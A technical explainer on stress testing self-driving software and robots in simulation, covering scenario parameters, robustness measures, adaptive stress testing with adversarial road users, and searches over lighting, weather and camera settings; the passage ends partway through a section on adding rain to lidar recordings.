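# Stress testing driving systems and robots in simulation with adversarial agents and varied environments

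## What a simulated stress test varies, runs and measures

Simulated stress testing means running the software of a self-driving car or robot in a deliberately difficult virtual world to find out where the software fails. Developers vary the surroundings, such as the light, weather or street layout, and add simulated drivers and pedestrians that behave in ways chosen to provoke mistakes. They do this partly because crashes are too rare in ordinary traffic for mileage alone to show whether a car is safe.

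### The system and the simulator

The *system under test* is the driving software or robot controller whose failures testers want to find. In driving tests it is normally an *automated driving system* (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver while it is active. Testers call the car it drives the *ego vehicle*. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual design as a chain of four modules. Sensing collects data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Perception uses the data to identify lanes, traffic lights, cars and people. Planning predicts where the cars and people will go and picks a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Some systems replace the last three modules with a single neural network. A mistake in any module can cause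 a crash, so a test of the complete system may reveal a failure without showing which module caused it.

An ADS also has an *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions its makers designed it for, such as road types, weather and speeds. The ODD limits what is worth varying in a test. A crash in thick fog is weak evidence against a system that is not meant to drive in fog, although it may be a reason to check whether the system can recognise fog.

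The simulator simulates everything outside the system under test. At each step, typically a small fraction of a second, it calculates where every object is, sends the system sensor readings, receives its steering and braking commands, and advances the simulation. How much it has to compute depends on which module is being tested. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* that a test of perception needs images or lidar data, which are hard to generate realistically, whereas a test of planning or control can use just the paths of the other road users. Lowering the sun therefore has no effect in a test that gives the planner a ready-made list of objects.

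Testers can also choose how much of the real machine to include. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving automated driving systems list set-ups that include progressively more of it: a simplified model of the software on an ordinary computer, the nearly final software, the final hardware of one subsystem, and a real vehicle on a test track or test bed with partly virtual surroundings.

### From a sentence to a run

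A test usually begins as a sentence, such as "the car turns right while a bicycle crosses the street". *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) introduced the terms the field still uses for turning that sentence into a test a simulator can run. The sentence is a *functional scenario*. A *logical scenario* replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range. A *concrete scenario* fixes one value for each parameter, and only at this level can a test run. *SceML* (2021), which presents a modelling framework for such tests, illustrates these levels with the bicycle example. Its logical scenario has a lane 2.5 to 3.5 metres wide, a car speed of 1.0 to 2.0 metres per second and a bicycle speed of 0.8 to 1.2 metres per second. One concrete scenario from those ranges has a 3.0-metre lane, with the car moving at 1.3 metres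 per second and the bicycle at 1.0.

*On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) formalizes the same idea. A logical scenario is a set of pairs $(\psi_i, [a_i, b_i])$, each a parameter with its lowest and highest value. A concrete scenario is a set of pairs $(\psi_i, x_i)$ in which every $x_i$ lies between $a_i$ and $b_i$.

Menzel and colleagues also let a logical scenario include a probability distribution for each parameter and conditions that relate parameters to each other (for example, an overtaking car must be faster than the car it overtakes). Without some account of how likely the parameter values are, a test campaign can find failures but not show how often they would happen.

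Suppose a car turns right into a side street at dusk, and a pedestrian walks into its path from behind a van parked at the right-hand kerb a little past the corner. Four parameters describe the case. The ranges and both runs in the table are invented, but the walking speeds are in line with the 1 to 2 metres per second that *Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation using a parameter optimisation technique* (2020) gives as a sample range for pedestrians.

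| Parameter | Range | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun elevation (angle above the horizon) | −6° to +5° | +3° | −4° |
| Van position (corner to rear of van) | 6 to 20 m | 14 m | 8 m |
| Pedestrian delay (from the car crossing the stop line to the first step off the kerb) | 0 to 4 s | 2.5 s | 3.0 s |
| Walking speed | 0.8 to 2.0 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s |

The four ranges contain 12 × 15 × 9 × 13 = 21,060 concrete scenarios when divided into steps of one degree, one metre, half a second and a tenth of a metre per second. At 30 seconds a run, one computer would need about a week to run them all. A realistic description of a junction has many more than four parameters, and each new one multiplies the total.

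### What holds still and what acts

Sun elevation, van position, fog density and road layout are *environment parameters*, settings of the simulated surroundings that the tester fixes before the run and that don't change during it. The pedestrian is not an environment parameter, because the pedestrian acts during the run. Ding and colleagues make this distinction in defining a driving scenario, which they divide into three components: the static environment, the starting state of the moving objects, and the behaviour of those objects over time.

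An *adversarial agent* is a simulated car, pedestrian or other actor whose behaviour the tester, or more often a search program, chooses to make the system under test fail. The program can set a pedestrian's delay and walking speed before the run. Once the car under test crosses the stop line, the pedestrian follows those settings whatever the car does. Alternatively, the program can decide at every step of the run whether the pedestrian waits, walks or hurries, based on where the car is. A car that cuts in can likewise follow a set path or wait until the car under test has the least room. Ding and colleagues describe the set path as less flexible but easier to control.

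The extra freedom greatly increases the number of possible scenarios. If the pedestrian has three options every half second for six seconds, there are $3^{12}$ = 531,441 ways to cross the street for each combination of sun and van positions.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) give a general notation in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. They call the adversary's changes to the environment *disturbances*, and write the whole sequence of them as $\mathbf{x}$ and the resulting history of the simulated world as $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$. The function $f$ contains both the simulator and the system under test. It is a "black box", meaning that the tester can feed in an $\mathbf{x}$ and observe the result but need not know (and with a large neural network usually cannot work out) what happens inside. *Falsification* is the search for any $\mathbf{x}$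 whose history $f(\mathbf{x})$ breaks a stated safety requirement. Researchers hold competitions in falsification, and Ernst (2021) describes the task in *ARCH-COMP 2021* as finding initial conditions and time-varying inputs that steer a model into a violation, so it covers both fixed settings and changing behaviour.

People use the phrase "concrete scenario" both for the settings of a run and for the record of what happened in it. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*. The settings specify a starting scene but not which models of the car and the other actors will simulate it, and the record exists only once those models have run. So the four numbers of Run B can produce one record with last month's driving software and a different one with this month's. A developer who keeps a library of past failures has to rerun the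 settings after every update, because an old record is evidence only about the software version that produced it.

### Closing the loop

In *closed-loop simulation*, the actions of the system under test change the input it receives next. Herzner and Gonzalez-Arjona describe the technique in *Closed-Loop Testing* (2019) as feeding the system's output back into the test environment. If the ego vehicle brakes half a second earlier in the dusk turn, the next camera image is taken from further back, the van hides a different part of the pavement, and a pedestrian who reacts to the car may behave differently.

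The alternative is to replay a recording. The European Union's 2022 rules, which the European Commission has since amended, define this as open-loop testing, in which the virtual environment does not respond to what the system does. Suppose the driving software receives footage of the dusk turn filmed from a real car. Even if the software issues a braking command in time, the next frame still shows the view from a car that kept moving. The replay can show whether the software detected the pedestrian, and how soon, but not whether the car would have stopped.

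In some tests, the simulator lets the ego vehicle move freely but makes all the other vehicles follow recorded trajectories. Ding and colleagues describe this kind of replay for an intersection. It works as long as the ego vehicle drives much as the original car did. If the ego vehicle drives more cautiously, the vehicle behind may hit it, because vehicles on recorded trajectories can't react by slowing down.

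Simulators often include randomness as well, for instance in sensor noise or the behavior of background traffic. The European Union's rules require that manufacturers be able to rerun these models deterministically. Otherwise an engineer might not be able to reproduce a crash to look for its cause.

### Failure, and by how much

The *failure criterion* is the rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure. In the dusk turn, a run fails if the gap between the car's body and the pedestrian drops below 0.5 metres while the car is moving. The car must be moving so that a pedestrian squeezing past a stationary car doesn't count as a failure.

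A bare pass or fail gives a search program little to work with, since ten thousand passes all look alike. Corso and colleagues therefore recommend a measure of how safe each run was, so that the search can move towards runs that were less safe. The *robustness value* is such a measure. It is positive if the run met the requirement, negative if the run broke it, and its size gives the margin. In the dusk example, with $g(t)$ for the gap at time $t$,

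$$\rho = \min_t \,\bigl(g(t) - 0.5\bigr),$$

where $t$ ranges over the moments when the car is moving.

In both invented runs, the car takes the turn at 5 metres per second, the stop line is 10 metres before the corner, and the van is 6 metres long and 2 metres wide. In Run A the pedestrian comes into view about 4.2 seconds after the car crosses the stop line, when the car still has 9 metres to go. It brakes gently and stops 2.1 metres short, so $\rho = 2.1 - 0.5 = +1.6$. In Run B the pedestrian comes into view after 4.25 seconds, but the van is closer to the corner and the car has less than 3 metres left. It brakes hard and stops 0.2 metres short. Nobody is hurt, but $\rho = 0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$, so the run is a failure.

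To find out whether the dusk contributed to the failure, the tester can rerun B with the sun back at +3° and everything else unchanged. At 5 metres per second, a tenth of a second corresponds to half a metre, so if better light let the software detect the pedestrian a tenth of a second sooner, the robustness value would rise from −0.3 to +0.2 and the failure would disappear.

The measure has weaknesses that affect what a search finds. With this formula, the value can never fall below −0.5 because the gap cannot be smaller than zero, so a nudge at walking pace and a fatal impact get the same score. Ding and colleagues list alternatives, including time-to-collision, which for two cars in a lane is the distance between them divided by the speed at which the rear car is closing in. Another weakness, which Corso and colleagues note, is that when a requirement combines several quantities, the one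 with the largest numbers tends to dominate the robustness value.

A car could also pass by waiting at the stop line forever, because it would never come near the pedestrian. To rule this out, the tester needs a second requirement, for example that the car complete the turn within 60 seconds. The requirement to stay clear of the pedestrian must *always* hold, so its robustness value comes from the worst moment of the run, while the requirement to complete the turn must *eventually* come true, so its value comes from the best moment.

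### A robot and a cup

The same parts apply to robots, which Corso and colleagues include among the systems their methods cover. In another invented example, a robot arm has to pick up a cup. The logical scenario varies the brightness of the lamp over the table (50 to 1,000 lux), the angle of the camera (up to 10 degrees from its installed position) and the positions of the cup, a bowl and a bottle on the table. The requirement is of the "eventually" kind, because the cup must be at least 10 centimetres above the table at some moment within 20 seconds. A run in which the arm lifts the cup to 25 centimetres has a robustness value of +15 centimetres. If the gripper misses and the cup stays on the table, the value is −10 centimetres.

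This test varies only environment parameters. It would include an adversarial agent only if the tester added one, such as a simulated hand that moves the cup. The simulation is still closed-loop, since a clumsy first attempt pushes the cup aside and the next camera image shows it in its new place. A run in which the arm sweeps the bottle to the floor and then lifts the cup counts as a success unless the tester has written a rule about the bottle.

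### What the tests are for

Which tests to run, and what to conclude from them, depends on the tester's goal. Falsification, the search for failures, is common, but according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), such searches tend to settle on a single failure and leave other possible failures unexplored. A proposed UN Global Technical Regulation, as summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to test virtually, on tracks and on real roads, and to document a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

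People hold four competing views about the purpose of simulated stress tests. Some think the tests should find the worst failures, which calls for *failure-aware stress testing*, a method that aims to find and describe failures and uses each result to choose the next test. Others want a failure rate, because almost any system will fail somewhere if the search is hard enough, and a decision about deployment depends on how often it fails. Advocates of *coverage*, the share of a defined set of conditions or combinations of conditions that the tests have exercised, worry most about untested parts of the ODD. The most reserved view is that simulation can only prepare for evidence from the road, because of the *reality gap*, the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real situation.

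## The case for searching for failures with adversarial road users

Good driving systems seldom fail, so random testing takes a long time to find a failure. Suppose one run in a million ends in a collision and each run takes 30 seconds. A computer that chooses runs at random would need about 347 days, on average, to produce one collision. A search program can use the results of earlier runs to find where the car came closest to a collision, then test similar conditions in the next run.

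Engineers also need specific failures, because a failure rate doesn't show them what to fix. A search returns the exact settings and actions that made the car fail. An engineer can replay them, stop at the moment the braking came too late, change the software and replay them again. Mathematical proof would in principle be better, since it can show that no failure exists, but Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that proof methods have difficulty with large systems, so people often apply them only to simplified models or parts of the system. A search needs only a simulator that can run the real software.

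The case for letting the search control other road users is that software that drives well alone can still drive badly around other cars. *Stress Testing Autonomous Racing Overtake Maneuvers with RRT* (Bak, Betz and colleagues, 2021) cites a simulated race held in June 2021 as part of the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a contest between university teams. In the qualifying stage, where each car drove alone, the fastest 14 of the 16 cars set lap times within half a second of each other. When the cars raced together, 12 of the 16 teams were eliminated for causing crashes with other cars or the wall.

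### Falsification as minimisation

Falsification becomes a minimisation problem once every run has a robustness value. In the notation of the previous section, the program looks for

$$\mathbf{x}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{x}} \; \rho\bigl(f(\mathbf{x})\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ contains everything the tester controls, $f$ runs the simulation and $\rho$ scores it. The program can stop as soon as it finds a value below zero.

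A program might start from Run A of the dusk turn, where $\rho = +1.6$, move the van two metres towards the corner, run the test again and keep the change if $\rho$ falls. A program that only accepts changes that lower $\rho$ can get stuck at settings where every small change makes the car safer, even though a much more dangerous situation exists elsewhere. Simulated annealing, one of the methods Lee and colleagues list, deals with this by sometimes accepting a change that raises $\rho$, and doing so less often as the search goes on.

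This works on anything that produces a score, but it treats each run as a single block. The pedestrian's first four seconds may have been perfect for causing a crash and only the last two wrong, and the method makes no use of that. The robustness value can also be a poor guide. Bak and colleagues expect it to work badly in racing, where good controllers constantly drive close to the edge of the track and so have low values even when nothing is wrong.

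A more serious problem is that the run with the lowest robustness value may be absurd. Lee and colleagues cite an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. A search with enough freedom can nearly always produce a collision like that, so they search for the most probable failure instead.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* (AST) searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Lee and colleagues write the goal as

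$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E.$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the whole simulation at step $t$, $x_t$ is the disturbance at that step, $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is how probable that disturbance is in that state, and $E$ is the set of states that count as failures. A disturbance can be a pedestrian's next movement, a gust of wind or an error in a sensor reading. The tester has to supply the probabilities, from data or from expert judgement.

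To solve this, AST treats the search as a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of making decisions in sequence. Such a process has states, actions, a rule for how each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. In AST the decision-maker is the adversary. Its actions are the disturbances, and the simulator, with the system under test inside it, supplies the rule for what happens next. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward, can then do the searching. The reward is

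$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every step before the end.} \end{cases}$$

The constant $R_E$ is zero or more, and *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) notes that testers generally set it to zero. The miss distance $d$ measures how far the run was from a failure, which gives the adversary a quantity to improve before it has found any failures.

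The reward uses logarithms because reinforcement learning adds rewards, while the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The logarithms of those probabilities add up to the logarithm of their product, which increases as the product increases. Every failing run gets the same $R_E$ at the end, so the failing run with the highest total reward is the most probable one.

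In the dusk turn, the adversary decides every half second, for six seconds, whether the pedestrian walks on at 1.2 metres per second, hurries at 2.0 or stops. This example uses invented probabilities of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 for the three choices, though a realistic model would make them depend on where the car is. At one step, the car is 4 metres from the corner and the pedestrian is still behind the van. The adversary picks "hurry" and receives a reward of log 0.015 = −4.20, compared with log 0.98 = −0.02 for "walk on". Over the next half second, the car moves 2.5 metres without braking, because the van still hides the pedestrian, and the pedestrian covers 1.0 metre instead of 0.6. The adversary then decides again from this new state.

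After twelve such steps the run is over. Three possible runs compare as follows.

| The pedestrian's twelve steps | Probability of the sequence | Sum of logarithms | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks on throughout | 0.78 | −0.24 | +1.6 |
| Hurries twice, otherwise walks on | 1 in 5,400 | −8.60 | −0.1 |
| Hurries once, stops once, otherwise walks on | 1 in 16,000 | −9.70 | −0.5 |

A program that minimises the robustness value returns the run in which the pedestrian stops in front of the car. AST returns the run with two hurried steps, which is less severe but three times as probable.

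The penalty must be large enough to make an uneventful run score worse than a failure. If the uneventful run loses only its miss distance of 1.6 metres, its total is −0.24 − 1.6 = −1.84. That is higher than the total for either failure, so the adversary would learn to leave the pedestrian alone. Lee and colleagues therefore require a large enough gap between the reward for a failure and the penalty for missing one. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018) subtract 10,000 plus 1,000 times the distance between car and pedestrian, which would put the uneventful run's total below −11,000.

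Adaptive stress testing (AST) ignores how bad a failure is. Once it finds a failure, it searches only for more probable ones, so a light touch at walking pace can replace a fatal impact as its result. The probability it reports is for a single sequence of events, and estimating the overall probability of failure requires other methods.

### Four ways to run the search

*Monte Carlo tree search* builds a tree whose branches are the disturbances it has tried so far. At each point $s$ in the tree it follows the branch $x$ with the highest value of

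$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}},$$

where $Q$ is the average total reward from that branch, $N(s)$ and $N(s,x)$ count the visits to the point and to the branch, and $c$ sets how much the search favours branches it has rarely tried. When it leaves the known part of the tree, it finishes the run with random disturbances and updates the averages along the way.

Lee and colleagues adapted this method to simulators that hide their internal state. The adversary picks a *seed*, the number that starts the simulator's random number generator, and the seed determines the disturbance. To get back to an earlier moment, the program replays the same seeds from the start. But neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the search cannot make small adjustments to a good disturbance.

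*Deep reinforcement learning* can make such adjustments. It trains a neural network to choose a disturbance based on the state, and after each batch of runs it shifts the network towards disturbances that earned higher rewards. What the network learns in one state carries over to similar ones, but training needs a large number of runs to converge.

A *rapidly exploring random tree* (RRT), a method from robot path planning, needs no reward. The program picks a random point in the space of possible situations, finds the closest situation already simulated, and briefly continues the simulation from there with each available disturbance. This pushes the tree into situations it has not yet reached. The simulator must be able to save and reload its state, and the tester must define what "closest" means. Lee and colleagues object that there is no obvious way to measure distance when a state combines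 many kinds of quantity, such as speeds, positions and lane numbers.

*Genetic search* keeps a population of complete tests, scores each with one run, combines the settings of the best ones and makes random changes. It easily handles a mix of numbers and categories, which suits settings that stay fixed during a run. Testers can also use it to evolve a list of actions for a simulated driver, but the driver then follows the list whatever the car under test does.

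### From aircraft to a pedestrian crossing

AST began in aviation. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to tell pilots how to avoid each other. They searched for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The team received the system as compiled software with a hidden internal state, so they used tree search over seeds. They tested encounters involving two or three aircraft and reported the results to the developers. This is good evidence that the method can run on industrial software that testers cannot see inside.

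They also built a differential version, which runs two systems side by side and rewards disturbances that make only one of them fail. They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the system ACAS X was to replace. A developer of driving software could compare this month's version with last month's in the same way, to look for situations that the update has made worse.

Koren and colleagues applied AST to driving with a deliberately simple test. A car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour on an otherwise empty two-lane road. The adversary sets each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The system under test is a standard car-following model, modified to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the car ahead. The model ignores anyone who has not yet stepped into the road, a weakness the researchers knew about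 and left in. They compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning. A reward closer to zero means a more ordinary sequence of events.

| Pedestrians at the start | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Deep learning: simulator steps | Deep learning: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
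| Two, on opposite sides | 1,610 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Deep reinforcement learning found a more probable failure than tree search every time. Much of the difference comes from sensor noise, which tree search could not reduce to zero, but deep reinforcement learning still does better when the tree-search rewards exclude the noise (−71, −15 and −104).

The evidence that deep learning is faster than tree search is weaker than it looks. Koren and colleagues write that deep learning needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did, but with the single pedestrian at 4 metres it needed 43%. They also multiplied tree search's average number of steps to a first collision by 100, to represent the effort needed to be confident in the result. Without that factor, tree search took about 18,500 steps to reach its first collision in the 4-metre layout, far fewer than deep learning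 needed to finish. Deep learning was still about 6 and 16 times faster in the other two layouts.

Koren and colleagues did not compare their search with random runs. In the 4-metre layout, a pedestrian who simply keeps walking gets hit, so random runs would probably have found that collision almost at once. It is also the collision they blame on the car, and it suggests that the car should look for pedestrians beyond the kerb. In the other two layouts they blame the pedestrian, who turns towards the car.

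Koren and colleagues assume that pedestrians on average hold their course, with normally distributed deviations, though they acknowledge that real pedestrians react to the car and to much else. Instead of the log-probability, they use $-\log(1+M)$, where $M$ measures how far a disturbance lies from the expected one, and this ranks failures differently. Ten steps with $M = 1$ receive a total penalty of 6.9, while one step with $M = 10$ receives only 2.4, yet under a normal distribution the ten small deviations are vastly more probable than the single large one. The failures in the table are therefore the least unusual by this measure, but not necessarily the most probable under the pedestrian model.

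### Reinforcement learning against simpler searches

Work from 2026 has made some of the missing comparisons, and reinforcement learning does not always perform best. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) trained an adversarial car to cause an accident among the cars behind it, which used adaptive cruise control with automatic lane changing, without being in one itself. The baseline was the *cross-entropy method*, which draws the parameters of a scripted manoeuvre at random, keeps the draws that came closest to causing a failure, draws the next batch near those, and repeats.

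On a multi-lane highway, the learning adversary found on average 155 failures in 1,000 samples and the baseline found 118. In a single-lane column of cars, the baseline found 528 and the learning adversary found 104. Chang and colleagues think the script may be part of the reason. That seems plausible, because a car in a single lane can do little except brake and accelerate, and if the script already contains the dangerous manoeuvre, a search only has to tune its parameters.

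The learning adversary also took more computing time. A highway simulation took 7.2 seconds with it and 2.2 seconds with the baseline. If each sample was one simulation, the baseline found about 54 failures per 1,000 seconds and the learning adversary about 21. But the learning adversary's highway crashes scored higher on a severity measure combining speed, braking and distance (0.40 against 0.23). The baseline could therefore be a reasonable choice for testers who want many failures quickly, and the learning adversary for those who want severe ones.

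The adversary's reward may matter more than its search method. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) tested two neural-network drivers on a simulated two-lane highway with one adversarial car. They counted only collisions in which the adversary had left the car under test enough room to react. They allowed each method 4,000 test runs and repeated each experiment at least ten times. Their baselines included random actions, a genetic search over fixed lists of actions, and an earlier reinforcement-learning adversary that earned the same reward for any collision.

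The genetic search beat both random actions and the earlier learning adversary, even though its simulated driver could not react to anything. But when Humeniuk and colleagues changed the learning adversary's reward to count only collisions with enough room, it beat the genetic search. An adversary rewarded for any crash uses its runs to produce crashes that the tester will discard.

AST has also spread to ships. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a ship's collision-avoidance system against two adversarial ships. Earlier versions of AST for ships let the adversary steer continuously, which tended to produce jerky, unrealistic courses. In this version, the adversary chooses up to five waypoints for each ship, and the reward penalises abrupt changes of direction. The collision-avoidance system has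 a known weakness in that it responds to only one threatening ship at a time.

The study compared three reinforcement-learning algorithms, training each one five times and testing it on the same 100 traffic situations used for training. An algorithm with a memory of earlier observations caused a collision in 66.8% of the situations on average. The same algorithm without memory caused one in 65.2%, and a different algorithm, soft actor-critic, in 51.8%. The 1.6-point gap between the first two is too small to mean much, because the results without memory ranged from 58% to 71%. Both baselines were also learning algorithms, so the study doesn't show how many collisions random waypoints would have caused. Random waypoints would certainly have taken less computing time, since each training run took about five to eight days.

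The more useful result for developers is that a search has to adapt to updated software before its results can show whether the software improved. Sitorus and colleagues took an adversary that caused collisions in 68% of situations and tested it against a modified system that turned left instead of right to avoid a ship. Its success rate fell to 19%. A developer who reused the old adversary could easily have mistaken that drop for a large improvement in safety. After further training against both versions, the adversary's success rate rose to 55%.

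### Finding different failures

The usual objection to these searches is that they keep finding the same failure. Because a search returns to whatever worked before, a developer who gets 500 crashes may have 500 copies of one mistake. AST is particularly prone to this. After the first failure, it searches by design only for more probable failures, and may just find likelier versions of the first.

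In their racing study, Bak and colleagues tried to find many kinds of crash and measured how far they had succeeded. They tested five path planners, the software that chooses the car's line. One had won a 2019 race for small autonomous cars, and each could complete a lap alone without crashing. In the tests, two cars with the same planner started one behind the other on a simulated track. Once a second, the adversary made the car in front drive 20% faster or 20% slower than the speed its planner had chosen.

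The search used a rapidly exploring random tree (RRT). To measure the distance between situations, it described each one only by how much of the track the rear car had completed and how far ahead the other car was. It covered only moments when the cars were close together. The baseline chose at random between going faster and going slower, and returned to the start after each crash or completed lap. Each method was run ten times, with 2,000 seconds of simulated driving per run.

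To avoid counting one crash many times, Bak and colleagues grouped crashes that happened close together on the track. They counted each group, and each ungrouped crash, as one distinct crash.

| Planner | Crashes, random | Crashes, RRT | Distinct crashes, random | Distinct crashes, RRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane switcher | 83 | 254 | 27.9 | 30.7 |
| Gap follower | 66 | 177 | 26.4 | 46.9 |
| Disparity extender (2019 winner) | 73 | 343 | 12.4 | 26.8 |
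| Frenet planner | 201 | 423 | 23.3 | 69.3 |
| Graph planner | 24 | 34 | 4.5 | 6.2 |

The objection is partly right. For the lane switcher, the RRT search found three times as many crashes as random testing but only a tenth more distinct ones. For the Frenet planner, however, it found three times as many distinct crashes, and in the second half of the track it found 219 crashes while random testing found 2. Random runs mostly crashed at the first few corners or reached the second half with the cars too far apart to collide. The RRT search could resume from a saved moment when the cars were still close.

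Bak and colleagues point out that longer random testing would not simply close the gap, because new kinds of crash become harder to find as more are found. They also warn against using the table to rank planners, since those that crashed least also overtook least.

Dynasto gets variety by changing the starting conditions. After training the adversary, Humeniuk and colleagues replay the actions that led to failures while a genetic search varies both cars' starting positions, speeds, lanes and angles. Of the 4,000 runs, 3,000 go to training and 1,000 to this second stage. The two stages together found roughly 60 to 70% more failures than the learning adversary alone (78% for the second driver in one comparison). They also did better than a less stable version that developed the adversary and the starting conditions at the same time.

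To sort the results, they describe each failure as a sequence of events, such as "the adversary cuts in, the adversary brakes, collision". They measure how different two failures are by counting the events that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other. For each driver, grouping by this measure reduced about 200 failures, with near-duplicates already removed, to about 12 patterns. The full method found about 50% more patterns than the learning adversary alone. The genetic search was not clearly better at finding patterns than choosing the starting conditions at random, so most of the added variety seems to come simply from varying those conditions.

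The number of different failures a search finds depends on how the tester defines "different". Grouping by place, as in the racing study, counts one programming mistake several times if it causes crashes at several corners, and merges two mistakes that cause crashes at the same corner. Grouping by sequence of events comes closer to identifying causes, and Humeniuk and colleagues checked their patterns by watching the recordings. In one pattern, the car under test fails to brake when the car ahead slows down. In another, it copies the adversary's lane change too closely and hits the adversary from the side. An engineer can start from these descriptions, although two failures with the same sequence of events can still have different causes in the software.

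## The case for searching for failures in lighting, weather and layout

Driving software can fail even when no other road user is involved. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TigAug*, mention a Tesla whose Autopilot software mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light and slowed down on the highway. A search that controls only cars and pedestrians would never find that failure.

Perception software usually consists of neural networks trained on examples, and such a network may come to rely on anything that stayed the same in its training data, such as the height of the camera or the colour of a table. When that thing changes, the network can go wrong even if a person would barely notice the difference. Engineers can't tell what a large network relies on by inspecting it, so they have to change the surroundings and see what happens. A failure caused by bad light also can't be blamed on another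 driver, as long as the light falls within the system's operational design domain (ODD).

### Three ways to change the surroundings

The most direct way to vary the conditions is to change the simulator's settings. If a tester lowers the sun in the dusk turn, the simulator redraws the whole street. Shadows lengthen, one side of the van darkens, and both keep changing correctly as the car moves. The test also stays closed-loop. But a simulator shows only the effects programmed into it, and these often don't include glare inside the lens or the grain of a real camera image in poor light. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated robot tests, changes the colour and direction of the light and switches shadows on and off. It imitates blur and fog separately, as faults in the camera image.

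Testers can instead alter recordings from real sensors. A photograph taken from a car contains real textures, sensor noise and any glare, so the tester adds only the effect of interest. The method misses everything else the effect would have changed. Rain added to a picture of a sunny street leaves sharp shadows on a dry road, and the other drivers still drive as they did in the sun. A fog filter without distance data can't hide far objects more than near ones. Like any replay, the test is open-loop, meaning the system's actions don't change what happens next, so it can reveal a perception error but not a crash.

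A third option is a learned image model, trained on many photographs of places such as streets or kitchens. The tester can use it to generate a new image or to edit an existing one, for example by turning a dry street at noon into a wet one at night. The model can change reflections, shadows and glare together without anyone programming them. However, nothing forces the result to obey the laws of optics. A shadow may point towards the sun, and the noise may not match that of the car's own camera. The model may also erase a pedestrian, so that the tester wrongly counts a correct "nobody there" as a failure. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) add in *How Do We Fail?* that attacks from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of learned image model, need a lot of data to produce realistic results and don't consider sequences of observations. Driving software tracks objects across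 frames, so a single convincing image is not enough to test it.

### Searching a driving simulator's settings

In *SADA*, Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020) searched for simulator settings that make a system fail. One system they tested was a neural network that drives from camera images in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. They varied the camera's height and tilt, and chose the weather from presets such as "clear sunset". They counted the network as failing if it completed 60% or less of its routes.

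They first ran 1,000 random combinations of settings, which is about ten days of computing at 15 minutes each. They kept the 100 worst and trained a GAN to produce more like them. The GAN produces only the settings, and the simulator draws the images. They then added the GAN's proposals to the pool and trained again, a step they call boosting. They did the same for an object detector, using eight parameters such as camera distance and light direction, and 20,000 rendered images for each class of object.

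The table gives the share of each method's proposed settings that made the system fail. Gaussian process regression is a standard statistical technique, used here to predict the system's score from the settings.

| Method | Driving straight | Driving, one turn | Driving between random points | Object detector, average of 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 8% | 18% | 48% | 45.7% |
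| Gaussian process regression | 100% | 100% | 100% | 45.3% |
| GAN with boosting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80.5% |

A guided search clearly beats random settings for the driver, but with only three parameters, ordinary regression did as well as the GAN. The GAN's extra complexity was worthwhile only for the detector, which had eight parameters. The 100% is the share of the search's proposed settings that were bad, not the driver's overall failure rate.

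Weather affected the driving network least, which Hamdi and colleagues take as a sign that its training had made it insensitive to weather. Small changes in the camera's height and tilt affected it a great deal. A car's camera is bolted in place, so this sensitivity matters when a developer moves the same software to a different model of car, which is the use the researchers have in mind.

### Adding rain and fog to recordings

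Delecki and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to rain. They took 123 scenes of 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, which a real car had recorded in clear weather. They altered the lidar data with a physics-based model of how rain scatters laser light, which deleted some points, shifted the measured distance of others, and put some where the beam would have bounced off a raindrop. The adversary was a tree search over random seeds, as in the aircraft tests.

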